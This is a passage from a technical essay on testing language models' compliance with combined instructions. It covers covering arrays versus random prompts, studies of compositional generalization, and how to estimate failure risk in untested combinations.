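Next, the tester chooses 80 new topics, enough for 80% power to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 40%. On each topic, the model answers the original prompt 3 and five altered copies. Each copy replaces one partner of "no commas" with a constraint that was off. This takes 480 responses.

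| Version of prompt 3 | Comma failures in 80 responses |
|---|---|
| original | 33 (41%) |
| three paragraphs replaced | 32 (40%) |
| word limit replaced | 35 (44%) |
| bullets replaced | 16 (20%) |
| lowercase replaced | 30 (38%) |
| closing phrase replaced | 29 (36%) |

On 24 topics, the response has commas in the original version but not in the version without bullets, and on seven topics the reverse is true. McNemar's statistic is 17²/31 = 9.3, and the p-value is about 0.002. This is below 0.02, the threshold for the smallest p-value with five comparisons and q at 10%, so the tester flags bullets.

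The effect might still depend on the other constraints in prompt 3. To check this, the tester finishes by writing four-constraint prompts on 200 new topics, with varied wording. Each prompt includes "no commas", "bullets" and two other constraints chosen at random. Each also has two matched versions, one that replaces "bullets" and one that replaces "no commas", which makes 600 responses in total.

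The "no commas" instruction fails in 71 of 200 responses (35.5%) when the prompt also asks for bullets, and in 37 of 200 (18.5%) when it doesn't. The presence effect is 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 26. The bullet instruction fails in nine responses with "no commas" and eight without it, so adding "no commas" probably raises the bullet failure rate by less than 5 points, if at all.

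After 1,200 responses, the tester has confirmed that bullets make the comma rule harder to follow. This effect probably doesn't depend on a third constraint. Any particular third constraint appears in only a quarter of the final prompts, so an effect that occurred only with that constraint would have to be 68 points in those prompts to average 17 overall.

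## Do covering arrays find more failures than random prompts?

In software testing, covering arrays usually find more failures than random tests, though often by a small margin. No published trial seems to have compared the two for combined instructions. Random prompts are easier to generate, so a covering array is worth the extra work only if it finds enough additional failures.

### What random tests miss

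A covering array can find more failures than the same number of random tests only by including combinations that the random tests would miss. *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* (Arcuri and Briand, 2012) treats this problem mathematically. In a simple case with on/off parameters, a random test has a 1 in 4 chance of containing a particular pair of settings. N random tests therefore contain that pair at least once with probability 1 − (3/4)^N, while a pairwise array always contains it.

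| On/off parameters | Tests in the shortest pairwise array | Chance that as many random tests contain a given pair of settings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 6 | 82% |
| 56 | 9 | 92% |
| 1,716 | 14 | 98% |

The array's lead shrinks from 24 points to 2 because more parameters require a longer array, and the extra tests help random selection too. The lead is larger when each parameter has more values. With five values each, a pairwise array needs at least 25 tests, and 25 random tests have only a 64% chance of containing a given pair of values.

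Covering arrays also have a smaller advantage over random tests when most failures need only one or two settings. Thirteen tests can cover every triple of settings for ten on/off parameters. Thirteen random tests contain a given triple 82% of the time and a given pair 98% of the time, so a 3-way array will find few of these simpler failures that random tests miss.

Conflicts between options increase a covering array's advantage over random prompts. Suppose the writing assistant had an eleventh option that conflicted with each of the other ten. Only one of the 1,025 permitted prompts would contain it, so random selection from those prompts would almost never test it. A covering array has to include that prompt. When there are few conflicts, no option is this rare.

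*Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* compares how often the methods test the combination of values that causes a failure. When the covering array's strength equals the number of values in that combination, the difference is normally only 10% to 30%. Adaptive random testing, which selects tests to be as different from each other as possible, can greatly improve on plain random testing, depending on the implementation.

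### When the failure doesn't always appear

These calculations assume that failures are repeatable. If they aren't, the array loses much of its advantage. The table shows this for the writing assistant's nine-prompt design from earlier, with each prompt run once. It gives the chance of seeing a failure that a particular pair causes, averaged over the 45 pairs.

| How often the pair causes a failure | Nine-prompt covering design | Nine random prompts with four constraints |
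|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 60% | 64% | 53% |
| 30% | 34% | 31% |
| 10% | 12% | 11% |

Both methods include each pair 1.2 times on average. The covering design spreads these appearances more evenly, but that doesn't help much unless one appearance is likely to reveal the failure.

A large budget also reduces the advantage of covering arrays over random prompts. In the earlier calculation, getting 200 responses for every pair of 36 constraints took 21,000 responses. If a tester chose those prompts at random and none of the constraints conflicted, nearly every pair would still appear between 160 and 240 times. A covering array is therefore most useful for a quick first screening for pairs that fail almost every time.

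### Does more coverage mean more faults found?

A tester can ask whether test sets with higher combinatorial coverage find more faults, instead of comparing two methods. Combinatorial coverage is the share of all t-way combinations that a test set contains. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined this question in eight open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. They generated 295,624 test sets of two to 50 tests using plain and adaptive random selection, and built none of them as covering arrays.

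Coverage of triples predicted the number of faults best. Coverage of single values and pairs soon reaches 100% and then can't distinguish better sets from worse ones. There are so many combinations of four or more values that every small set covers only a tiny share of them. On average, triple coverage accounted for 59% of the variation in faults found by the plain random sets. It accounted for 95% in one scenario for the search tool grep, but only 4% in one for the compression tool gzip.

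Some of the relationship between coverage and faults found probably comes from the number of tests in each set. A set of 50 tests covers more triples than a set of two, and it would find more faults even if covering triples made no difference. For the three largest projects, the researchers also defined each fault as a list of value combinations and counted it as found when a test contained one of them. This definition itself favours sets with higher coverage.

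Coverage predicted less when the tester knew fewer of the parameters, and a tester of language models can never list every parameter. For the Linux kernel, the figure rose from 53% with the first 40% of the parameters to 81% with all 104.

### Higher strength, same code

Covering larger combinations of values doesn't always make the tests reach more of the program. In *On Use of Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs*, Czerwonka, at Microsoft, generated 100 test sets at each strength from one to five for four Windows utilities. For two of the utilities, the table shows the sets' median size and median branch coverage, the share of branches in the code that the tests ran.

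| Strength | File comparison tool: tests | File comparison tool: branches | Text search tool: tests | Text search tool: branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 61.4% | 25 | 54.9% |
| 2 | 81 | 67.8% | 126 | 60.6% |
| 3 | 405 | 68.0% | 655 | 60.8% |
| 4 | 1,250 | 68.1% | 2,873 | 60.9% |
| 5 | 3,607 | 68.1% | 10,669 | 60.9% |

Going from single values to pairs clearly helped, but higher strengths added almost nothing. For the text search tool, 24 of the 100 3-way sets did worse than the worst 2-way set, and two ran only 41% of the branches. In a third utility, however, coverage kept rising with strength. Czerwonka suggests that the larger number and variety of tests might explain this better than strength, and advises testers to generate several arrays instead of relying on one.

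Branch coverage isn't the same as finding faults, however. In the browser tests described earlier, the 4-way set found failures that the 3-way set missed.

### Synonyms and shuffled answers

The first experiments with combinatorial testing on language models were meant to show that the method was feasible. In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing*, Garn, Kampel and Leithner (2023) took yes/no questions and treated each word as a parameter and its synonyms as the values. They then used pairwise test sets to write new versions of each question. If the synonyms preserve the meaning, the correct answer stays the same, so the original answer can serve as the oracle. They ran the questions on two early models, T5 and LLaMA. The experiment varied how a question was worded, not what the response had to do, so it is only distantly related to testing combined instructions.

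Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues reordered the answer options in multiple-choice questions (*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, 2025). They used one of the sequence covering arrays described earlier, with six of the 24 possible orders, and counted a question as order-sensitive if GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer in any of the six. The share of order-sensitive questions ranged from 21% in marketing to 98% in algebra.

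In four subjects, the researchers also ran all 23 reorderings of each question. Compared with this full set, the six orders found 78% as many order-sensitive questions in US foreign policy, 88% in computer science, 90% in business ethics and 100% in algebra.

Six random orders might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't test them. If a model changes its answer in six of the 23 reorderings, six random reorderings will include at least one of those 88% of the time. In algebra the model got only 21% of the original questions right, worse than guessing, so almost any six orders would have produced a change. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same order, so chance caused some of the apparent order effects. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore suggest covering each sequence more than once.

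This experiment also differs from a test of combined instructions, because it measured whether the model chose the same answer each time, and no question added a constraint.

### Blurred photographs and mistyped questions

The closest available comparison is *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which compares covering arrays with random selection on AI models, using the same number of tests for each. Four models answered 1,500 questions about photographs. Wan and Wang changed the photographs in five ways, such as blur or low contrast, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors. Each change had four strengths, so every question had 20 × 20 = 400 combined versions. They recorded the results for all of these versions, so they could work out what any smaller set of tests would have found.

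The test included only questions that a model answered correctly in the original version and after each of the 40 changes was made on its own. When changes were combined, Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one joint version of 29% of these questions, and Qwen3-VL failed at least one of 26%, although fewer than 0.6% of the joint versions failed. Each affected question failed in about seven of its 400 joint versions on average. Testing the changes one at a time would have missed all of these failures.

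Each method then had 25 joint tests per question. The table shows the share of affected questions that it found.

| Model | Random | Pairwise array | Strongest changes first | Order learned from the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

The arrays found 6 to 15 points more failures than random selection, but starting with the strongest changes did even better. Wan and Wang explain that a failure often depends on the kind and strength of both the image change and the text change. A pairwise array covers combinations of only two of these four factors at a time, and covering every combination of all four takes the full 400 tests.

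The array figures are averages over 64 arrays. For Qwen2.5-VL, the worst array found 41%, slightly less than random selection, and the best found 61%.

Even the average lead over random selection may overstate the arrays' advantage. Some changes left the input as it was, such as a light typing edit that altered no word in a short question, and about 42% of all planned inputs duplicated another. Wan and Wang replaced an array's duplicates with the strongest untested changes, and these replacements could account for some of the array's lead.

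The failures were also unusually repeatable. When Wan and Wang reran the two Qwen models' failures, about 90% recurred, while fewer than 1% of matching passes failed when rerun. By the calculation above, a covering array's lead over random prompts should be smaller where failures are less repeatable.

These percentages don't carry over to instructions, because a typing error makes a question harder to read, whereas a ban on commas adds a requirement to the response. The ranking of the methods might still carry over. For instructions, "strongest first" would mean testing strict values early, such as a 150-word limit before a 300-word one. Learning from other models looks less promising, because the interfering pairs were only weakly consistent across the three models in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*. It also takes a lot of data. Wan and Wang estimate that building such a record from scratch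 for their models would take at least 327,000 queries.

### Predicting the combinations left out

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) raises a different objection to covering arrays, arguing that combinatorial methods aim for diversity and coverage but don't model or predict how interactions affect a model's behaviour. A tester who has run a pairwise array still has no estimate of how the model will behave on the combinations the array leaves out.

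Their alternative begins with every test that makes at most two changes to the input. Three kinds of change, each absent or at one of five strengths, give 216 combinations, 91 of which involve at most two changes. Arif and colleagues trained a small statistical model on the results of these 91 tests and used it to predict accuracy on the other 125. Over the whole range of combinations, the estimates were within 7 points of the true accuracy. The largest error was 11 points, in a region that contained only combinations of three fairly strong changes. Training on the simpler tests also gave better predictions than training on the same number of random ones.

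Arif and colleagues ran every combination of up to two changes and built no covering array, so their result isn't evidence for covering arrays over random tests. It also concerns average accuracy, so it can't be used to predict which individual responses will fail. Four of the five tasks use images. In the fifth, a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing after edits such as synonyms and typing errors. To do the same for the writing assistant, a tester would run each of the ten constraints alone and all 45 pairs, then predict the pass rates at loads of three and four.

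### A trial on instructions

Despite its similar name, *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure to guide tests of the code a model writes from a task description, not tests of whether the model follows combined instructions.

A direct trial could borrow the M3-Test method of recording every combination and then working out what smaller test sets would have found. This requires a small pool of constraints. Thirteen is a convenient number because 13 prompts with four constraints each can contain every pair exactly once. If the constraints are numbered from 0 to 12, the first prompt contains constraints 0, 1, 3 and 9, and the numbers in each later prompt are one higher than those in the previous prompt, with 0 following 12. Thirteen random prompts with four constraints each would miss 35% of the 78 pairs on average.

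Every constraint should be one that a program can check, and a single response should be able to satisfy all 13, which rules out conflicts. The trial would then go as follows:

1. Run all 715 possible four-constraint prompts on 40 topics, which takes 28,600 responses. Each pair appears together in 2,200 of them, enough to measure most presence effects on those topics to within two or three points.
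2. List the pairs with a presence effect above 10 points, for example. These are the interactions that a good method should find.
3. Draw 1,000 shuffled copies of the covering design and 1,000 random sets of 13 prompts, and look up their recorded responses on ten of the topics.
4. When a constraint fails, compare that prompt with matched versions on the other 30 topics. Count an interaction as found only if the failure rate is again higher with the suspected partner.
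5. Compare how many of the listed interactions each method finds with the same total number of responses.

The responses used for confirmation must count towards the total. Otherwise, a method that raised many false alarms would look better than it is.

The tester should repeat the comparison with several budgets, starting at one response per prompt. The calculations above predict that the covering design will have a clear lead only at small budgets, and only for pairs that fail most of the time. A third method could start with pairs that interfered in another model, to test whether the best method in M3-Test also works for instructions. A second pool that includes some conflicting constraints would test the case where random selection should do worst.

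## Does skill with familiar combinations carry over to new ones?

Most combinations stay untested, however a tester chooses the prompts. Whether the results predict performance on the rest depends partly on what the model has learned. A model that memorized particular pairs of instructions could pass every familiar pair and fail on others, while one that learned each instruction as a separate skill might handle any combination. Researchers call success on new combinations of elements that a model learned in other combinations "compositional generalization".

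### Three kinds of novelty

A prompt can combine familiar constraints that the model never saw together, contain more constraints than any prompt in its training, or include a constraint it never met. Suppose someone trains an open model on the writing assistant's ten constraints. Each kind of novelty then needs its own held-out test:

| What is new | Training prompts | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
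| the combination | four constraints each, never "no commas" with bullets | four constraints each, including both |
| the load | up to three constraints each, with every triple present | five constraints each |
| the constraint | only nine of the constraints, without lowercase | prompts that include lowercase |

Any set of constraints larger than those in training is also a new combination. If the training prompts include every triple, at least no unfamiliar pair adds to the difficulty.

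Each test also needs a comparison model trained on the same number of prompts, including some of the held-out kind. Without one, a low score may only mean that the test prompts are hard. For example, five constraints are harder to follow than three, even for a model trained on prompts with five.

Accuracy also depends on how much of a combination is new. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models to name several properties of an object, such as its size, shape and colour. They varied how many property values each test image shared with the most similar training image, while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared values. Almost every model was perfect when the whole combination was familiar, and all of them failed on values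 that were absent from training.

### What the model practised and what the tester checked

A covering array determines which combinations the test set contains. Training coverage is the share of combinations that appear in the model's training data. If a test set covers every pair and the model was trained on all of those pairs, its passes show that the training worked, but they are weak evidence about combinations it wasn't trained on.

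Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so a tester usually can't tell which combinations are new, but published training recipes give some idea. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on IFEval's 25 types of constraint and 29 others, with up to six constraints per prompt and 60,000 to 100,000 prompts in most experiments. If 60,000 prompts each contained five of the 54 types at random, every pair would appear about 420 times and every triple about 24 times, but the prompts would include at most 1.9% of the 3.2 million possible sets of five. A model trained this way would therefore have seen nearly every pair of common constraints but few of the sets of five.

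Popular combinations are likely to appear in both training data and tests. A model may therefore pass tested combinations more often than untested ones simply because it was trained more on the tested ones. Inventing constraints and keeping them private helps, but the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers chose the training combinations themselves.

### Robots that practised a quarter of the tasks

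The experiment closest to a covering array, reported in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used a simulated robot arm. Each task was to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. The robot was trained on 16 tasks, chosen so that every pair of values (object and container, object and button, container and button) appeared exactly once. It then succeeded in 78.2% of its attempts at the other 48 tasks. A robot trained on all 64 tasks succeeded in 78.6% overall.

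Both robots learned from the same total number of demonstrations, so the one trained on 16 tasks saw four times as many demonstrations of each task. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks worked better than training on all 64.

A robot trained on four tasks that together included every object, container and button (object 1 with container 1 and button 1, and so on) almost never succeeded at the other tasks. It may not have learned which part of the instruction determines the container, because each object always appeared with the same container. With between four and 16 training tasks, the robot generally succeeded more often at an unseen task when it had seen more of that task's three pairs (object and container, object and button, container and button).

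Wang and colleagues then gave the four-task robot one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. Its success rate on tasks outside the original four rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. They take this as a sign that the robot already had the separate skills but couldn't select the right ones. That seems plausible, but by then the robot had seen every task once, so the 54.7% doesn't measure success on unseen combinations.

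Pairs may have been enough here because the subtasks are independent, so the colour of the button doesn't affect how the arm grips a cup. In another task, the robot had to keep a container free for a second object, so the right place for the first object depended on a later part of the instruction. When the robot was trained on the same number of tasks but fewer different pairs of first object and reserved container, it more often made the mistake of putting the first object in the container reserved for the second object on unseen tasks. Instructions that shape the same text are probably more like this task than the one with cups and buttons.

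### New sequences that require nothing new

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters. They trained the models on 80% of the possible function sequences of a given length and tested them on the rest. "Direct" models gave only the final string, while "step-by-step" models also wrote out the string after each function.

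When the functions were random substitution tables, which replace each letter with another, direct models got none of the unseen sequences right, even with only two functions. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect. Direct models seemed to do much better with more natural functions, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, but many of the "unseen" sequences were equivalent to ones in the training data. For example, sorting a string and taking its most frequent letter gives the same result in either order. Direct models were 70% accurate when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training data, and 4% accurate when none did.

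Pruthi and colleagues also skewed the training data so that some functions rarely or never appeared in certain positions or next to certain other functions. Accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model as the positions in the test data differed more from those in training. With the substitution tables, skewing which functions appeared next to each other did less harm, and accuracy held up except in the most extreme cases. Step-by-step models did well on new combinations only when the sequences were about as long as those in training.

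A new combination of instructions can require nothing new from the model. Suppose a model rarely uses digits when told to write in lowercase and include the word "budget". Adding "no digits" creates a new triple, but the model's usual answers already satisfy it. A tester can check this by running the verifiers for the new combination on responses to prompts that contain only its familiar parts. If most of those responses pass, the combination is a poor test of generalization.

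Training examples can also fail to teach a combination if a one-step solution fits them. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to write short programs. They gave it 100 examples of two-step programs that had no one-step equivalent, with sample inputs chosen to rule out one-step solutions. The model then solved 18.3% of new two-step tasks within 64 attempts. When the example programs had a one-step equivalent, it solved fewer than 1%. Skill with two steps hardly carried over to three. After training on 250 two-step examples, the model solved about a third of new two-step tasks but only 2.2% of three-step ones.

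### More pictures or more combinations?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested the effects of the amount and variety of training data separately. Their networks learned to name two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. In one experiment, each property had three values, and each value appeared in only one training combination. After the researchers quadrupled the number of training images, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones.

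Adding combinations helped much more. With fewer than a tenth of all combinations in training, the networks did no better than chance on the rest. With a quarter to three quarters, they reached 60% to 80%. They exceeded 90% on most of the datasets only when training included more than three quarters of the combinations. This gives developers who want a model to combine instructions well a reason to add new combinations instead of more examples of the usual ones, although classifying images is much simpler than writing.

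### When two combinations per value are enough

In theory, a network can generalize from far fewer combinations if its internal representations have the right structure. A network turns each image into a list of numbers. The representation is linearly factored if the list r for a combination is the sum of one list for each property:

r(red, square) = u(red) + v(square)

The list for an unseen combination then follows from three that the network has seen, because everything except "blue" and "square" cancels out:

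r(blue, square) = r(blue, circle) − r(red, circle) + r(red, square)

Uselis and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained on two combinations per value can label all the others correctly. The proof requires exact factoring, and the lists for the n values of each property must be as independent as possible, together spanning 2n − 1 dimensions. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations would be enough to predict the other 80.

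The seen combinations also have to be connected through shared features. If red and blue appear only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars, no series of additions and subtractions of seen combinations can produce a red triangle.

Real networks only partly meet the condition. Using two combinations per value, Uselis and colleagues classified some properties in large pretrained vision models with over 90% accuracy, but others much less accurately.

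For two on/off constraints, the theorem is empty because two combinations per value already cover all four combinations, leaving no new ones to generalise to. A more serious difficulty is that constraints can compete for the same words. Being red doesn't make an object less square, and the network only has to recognise both properties, whereas a language model has to produce one text that satisfies every constraint. Even if the model's representation of the prompt is perfectly factored, with each instruction encoded separately, the text may not have room to satisfy them all. This competition may be one reason most models in Goldstein and colleagues' tests did worse when every constraint applied to the whole response.

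### Skill-Mix and what followed

In *Skill-Mix*, an influential early test of new combinations in language, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked models to write a few sentences about a topic, such as duelling, that showed several named skills, such as metaphor or red herring. They drew at random from 101 skills and 100 topics, which allows about 7.9 billion different requests with five skills. GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, did reasonably well with five skills, but three were too many for most models.

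The researchers couldn't inspect GPT-4's training data, so they used word frequencies to estimate how often the skills and topics would appear together. They concluded that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills used a combination that was absent from the training text, though that figure depends on the assumed frequencies. Familiarity seemed to matter, since leaving out the 17 most common skills made the test much harder for most models.

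Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, followed this up by controlling which skills the model saw combined in training. They set aside 48 of the 101 skills and fine-tuned LLaMA-2 13B on short texts that combined two or three of the other 53. The training also included texts that showed a single skill, drawn from all 101, so the model saw the 48 during fine-tuning, but only one at a time. They then tested it on combinations of the 48. The table gives the share of answers that got full marks.

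| Training texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| one skill each | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| one or two skills each | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| one to three skills each | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

Practice in combining some skills helped the model combine others. Adding two-skill texts to its training raised its score from 43% to 75% on pairs it had never seen, but helped much less when it had to combine more than two skills. On three skills, a model that had practised with three-skill texts scored 37%, compared with 25% for one that hadn't. Both scored at least 75% on two skills, so most of the drop comes from having to combine more skills, not from the novelty of combining three.

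GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the answers, which could have favoured the fine-tuned models, but the main findings held when Claude 3 Opus did the grading. More recently, *Skill Neologisms* (2026) taught Llama 3.2 3B two logic skills separately, each as a new item of vocabulary. The model could then show both skills in one text without being trained on them together.

### Constraints outside the training set

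IFEval's 25 types of constraint became a standard target for training, so a high score no longer shows that a model can follow an unfamiliar instruction. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 constraints that IFEval lacks. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. As Vasileva notes, how unfamiliar the constraints are is a separate matter from how many a prompt contains, and most IFBench prompts contain at most two.

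Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting. But they also chose difficult constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and did not include a comparison model trained on those 58 constraints. Some of the gap may therefore be due to difficulty.

Their training experiments are better evidence. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded when a verifier accepts its response, with 54 types of constraint that don't appear in IFBench. An earlier version of Tülu 3 improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, so part of the skill carried over to new constraints. The gains on IFBench were uneven, with the pass rate rising from 7.0% to 48.1% for word constraints but only from 45.3% to 53.1% for counting. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

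Other variations show what training has to include:

- Leaving out all length constraints or all keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out those on capital letters or format made little difference.
- Models trained on one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked at least as well as training on the tested range alone.
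- Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than stopping at three, although the test prompts never contain more than three.

A familiar constraint with an unfamiliar number is thus partly new. A model that keeps to 150 words may not keep to 40.

Peng and colleagues similarly found that training on five broad types of constraint improved performance on most of the types in IFEval. But when Goldstein and colleagues trained models on Pyatkin and colleagues' 29 additional constraints, the models' scores on section-by-section documents barely improved. Training on richer examples may carry over further. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), training a small Qwen3 model on about 900 expert-written tasks raised the share of criteria it met on held-out tasks from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost equal to a much larger model in the same family. On a separate benchmark,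 the small model's score for retaining instructions across a conversation rose from 23.6% to 45.7%.

In mid-2025, leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* now lists Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports 73.7% for an open-weight model. The constraints and their verifiers have been public since 2025, so today's high scores may reflect training on them as much as generalization. A good IFBench score also doesn't guarantee a similar score on other benchmarks. When Xu and colleagues tested seven open models on multi-turn conversations, the models' scores were only 46% to 67% of their IFBench scores, although the two benchmarks ranked the models similarly (a correlation of 0.82).

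### From pairs to triples

A model's pass rates on pairs of constraints set no mathematical lower limit on its pass rate for triples, because pairs and triples are tested with different prompts. A model could pass every pair 100% of the time and still fail every triple.

Here is an invented example. A letter to the landlord must stay within 120 words, give the temperature in each of five rooms, and describe what happened on four dates. The model needs 40 words for the basic letter, 50 more for the rooms and 50 more for the dates. It always includes the content but doesn't shorten one part to make room for another. If the length varies from letter to letter with a standard deviation of 10 words, the results are:

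| Demands in the prompt | Average length | All demands met |
|---|---|---|
| word limit, rooms | 90 words | 99.9% |
| word limit, dates | 90 words | 99.9% |
| rooms, dates | 140 words | 100% |
| word limit, rooms, dates | 140 words | 2% |

The three demands don't conflict, since a more concise letter could meet all of them in 80 words. The words needed add up, and the letter fails when the total exceeds the limit. A tester who recorded word counts as well as passes would have had warning of the failure.

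*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) offers a way to understand this gap. Its theorem, which a proof-checking program has verified, gives the conditions under which a network is certain to generalize. One condition is that every step of the network's computation has already received, in training, the inputs it will receive in the test. In Li's example, a network receives three on/off inputs and must output 1 if an odd number of them are on. It can do this in two steps, by checking whether the first two inputs differ and then whether that result differs from the third input. Training on six of the eight input combinations can be enough, because each step then receives all four of its possible input pairs.

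The four-row covering array from earlier contains every pair of settings, but it is not enough. Each row has an even number of inputs on, so the correct output is always 0. The final step receives only two of its four possible inputs, and a network that always outputs 0 would pass all four tests and fail the other four combinations. Testing pairs leaves a similar gap in the letter example, because no pair requires the model to describe the dates with only 30 words left.

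Trained networks can also learn rules about pairs of actions but fail on rules that involve more. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) describes transformers trained to predict the result of several actions in a row in small artificial worlds. The paper reports that they learned rules about two actions, such as one undoing another, and applied them to held-out cases with at least 93% accuracy. They failed when the rule was that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start, even when the sequences were long enough to contain the whole cycle.

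Success on all pairs is better evidence about triples when the constraints affect separate features of the text. A title, a required keyword and a closing phrase barely interfere with each other. The evidence is also stronger if the pairs pass by a wide margin, such as 90 words against a limit of 150, and if they pass on many topics and alongside varied other constraints. The writing assistant's nine-prompt design already includes 36 of the 120 triples, because each prompt has four constraints. For the remaining triples, a tester should start with those whose constraints all affect the same feature, such as length or layout, and use strict values.

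## How can the risk in untested combinations be estimated?

Even a careful test leaves most combinations of instructions untried. The nine-prompt design for the writing assistant misses 84 of the 120 triples. A tester may want to know both how often the assistant will break an instruction in ordinary use and whether some untested combination fails badly. Suppose the assistant always fails when a request combines three particular constraints, and one request in 1,000 does. Those requests add only 0.1 percentage points to the average failure rate, but a customer who needs that combination every day can't use the product. Random sampling is better for measuring the average failure rate, and systematic coverage is better for looking for bad combinations.

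### What coverage measures

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, distinguishes two measures of how well a test set covers t-way combinations, which are combinations of values for t parameters. "Total" coverage is the share of all t-way combinations that appear in the tests. "Simple" coverage is the share of t-parameter groups for which every combination appears. For example, four on/off parameters form six pairs, which have 24 value combinations in total. The tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111, where 1 means on, contain 19 of the 24, so total coverage is 79%. Only two of the six pairs appear in all four settings, so simple coverage is 33%.

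Total coverage can be misleading in instruction tests because it can be high even when no prompt combines two instructions. Suppose a test set has one prompt with no constraints and ten prompts with a different constraint each. For every pair of constraints, these 11 prompts include three of the four settings (both off, only the first on, only the second on), so their total coverage of pairs is 75%. The missing setting, with both constraints on, is the one that a test of combined instructions is meant to examine. It makes more sense to count only the pairs whose constraints appear together in a prompt, and by that count the 11 prompts cover none of the 45 pairs.

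Coverage doesn't measure the risk in untested combinations. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* describes these combinations as inputs for which no one has shown that the program works. The 7,489 tests of a NASA spacecraft left about 6% of pair settings untested, while a set of tests for TLS, which encrypts web traffic, left more than half untested. The TLS tests give more reason for concern, but all the untested pairs might work.

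A test that misses 20% of the pairs doesn't imply a 20% risk, because most of the missing pairs may be harmless and some of the tested ones may fail. Users also send some pairs more often than others, so the missing ones might appear in 1% of requests or in most of them. If nine of the writing assistant's 45 pairs are untested and spread at random, about three quarters of four-constraint prompts will contain at least one of them, because each such prompt has six pairs.

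Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, use a formula for situations that are rare in a model's data, and it works equally well here. Let B be the share of requests that contain an untested combination. Then

failure rate = (1 − B) × failure rate on tested requests + B × failure rate on untested requests.

If B is 20% and tested requests fail 5% of the time, the overall failure rate is between 4%, if untested requests never fail, and 24%, if they always do. If untested requests fail 8% of the time, the overall rate is 5.6%. Better coverage narrows the range, but estimating where the rate falls within it requires responses to the kind of request that the tests left out.

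### Sampling what users will send

To estimate the average, the tester draws requests at random, in proportion to how often users are likely to send them, and runs each one once. The draw should include topic and wording as well as constraints. The requests should be held out, meaning no one has used them to adjust the model or the wording of the instructions.

If 300 independent draws produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, by the formula given earlier for repeated runs. The bound depends only on the number of draws, so it is the same for 1,024 possible combinations as for 69 billion. However, it gives little information about rare combinations. If a combination that always fails occurs in one request in 1,000, 300 draws will miss it 74% of the time.

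Weighting the sample of combinations by expected use can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose 90% of requests have at most three constraints and fail 4% of the time, while the other 10% have more and fail 30% of the time. The average failure rate is 6.6%. But 83% of the assistant's 1,024 possible combinations have four or more constraints, so a tester who sampled combinations evenly would find a failure rate of about 26%. A company with a product in use can take the weights from its request logs. Before launch, it has to guess the weights and should calculate the average under more than one guess.

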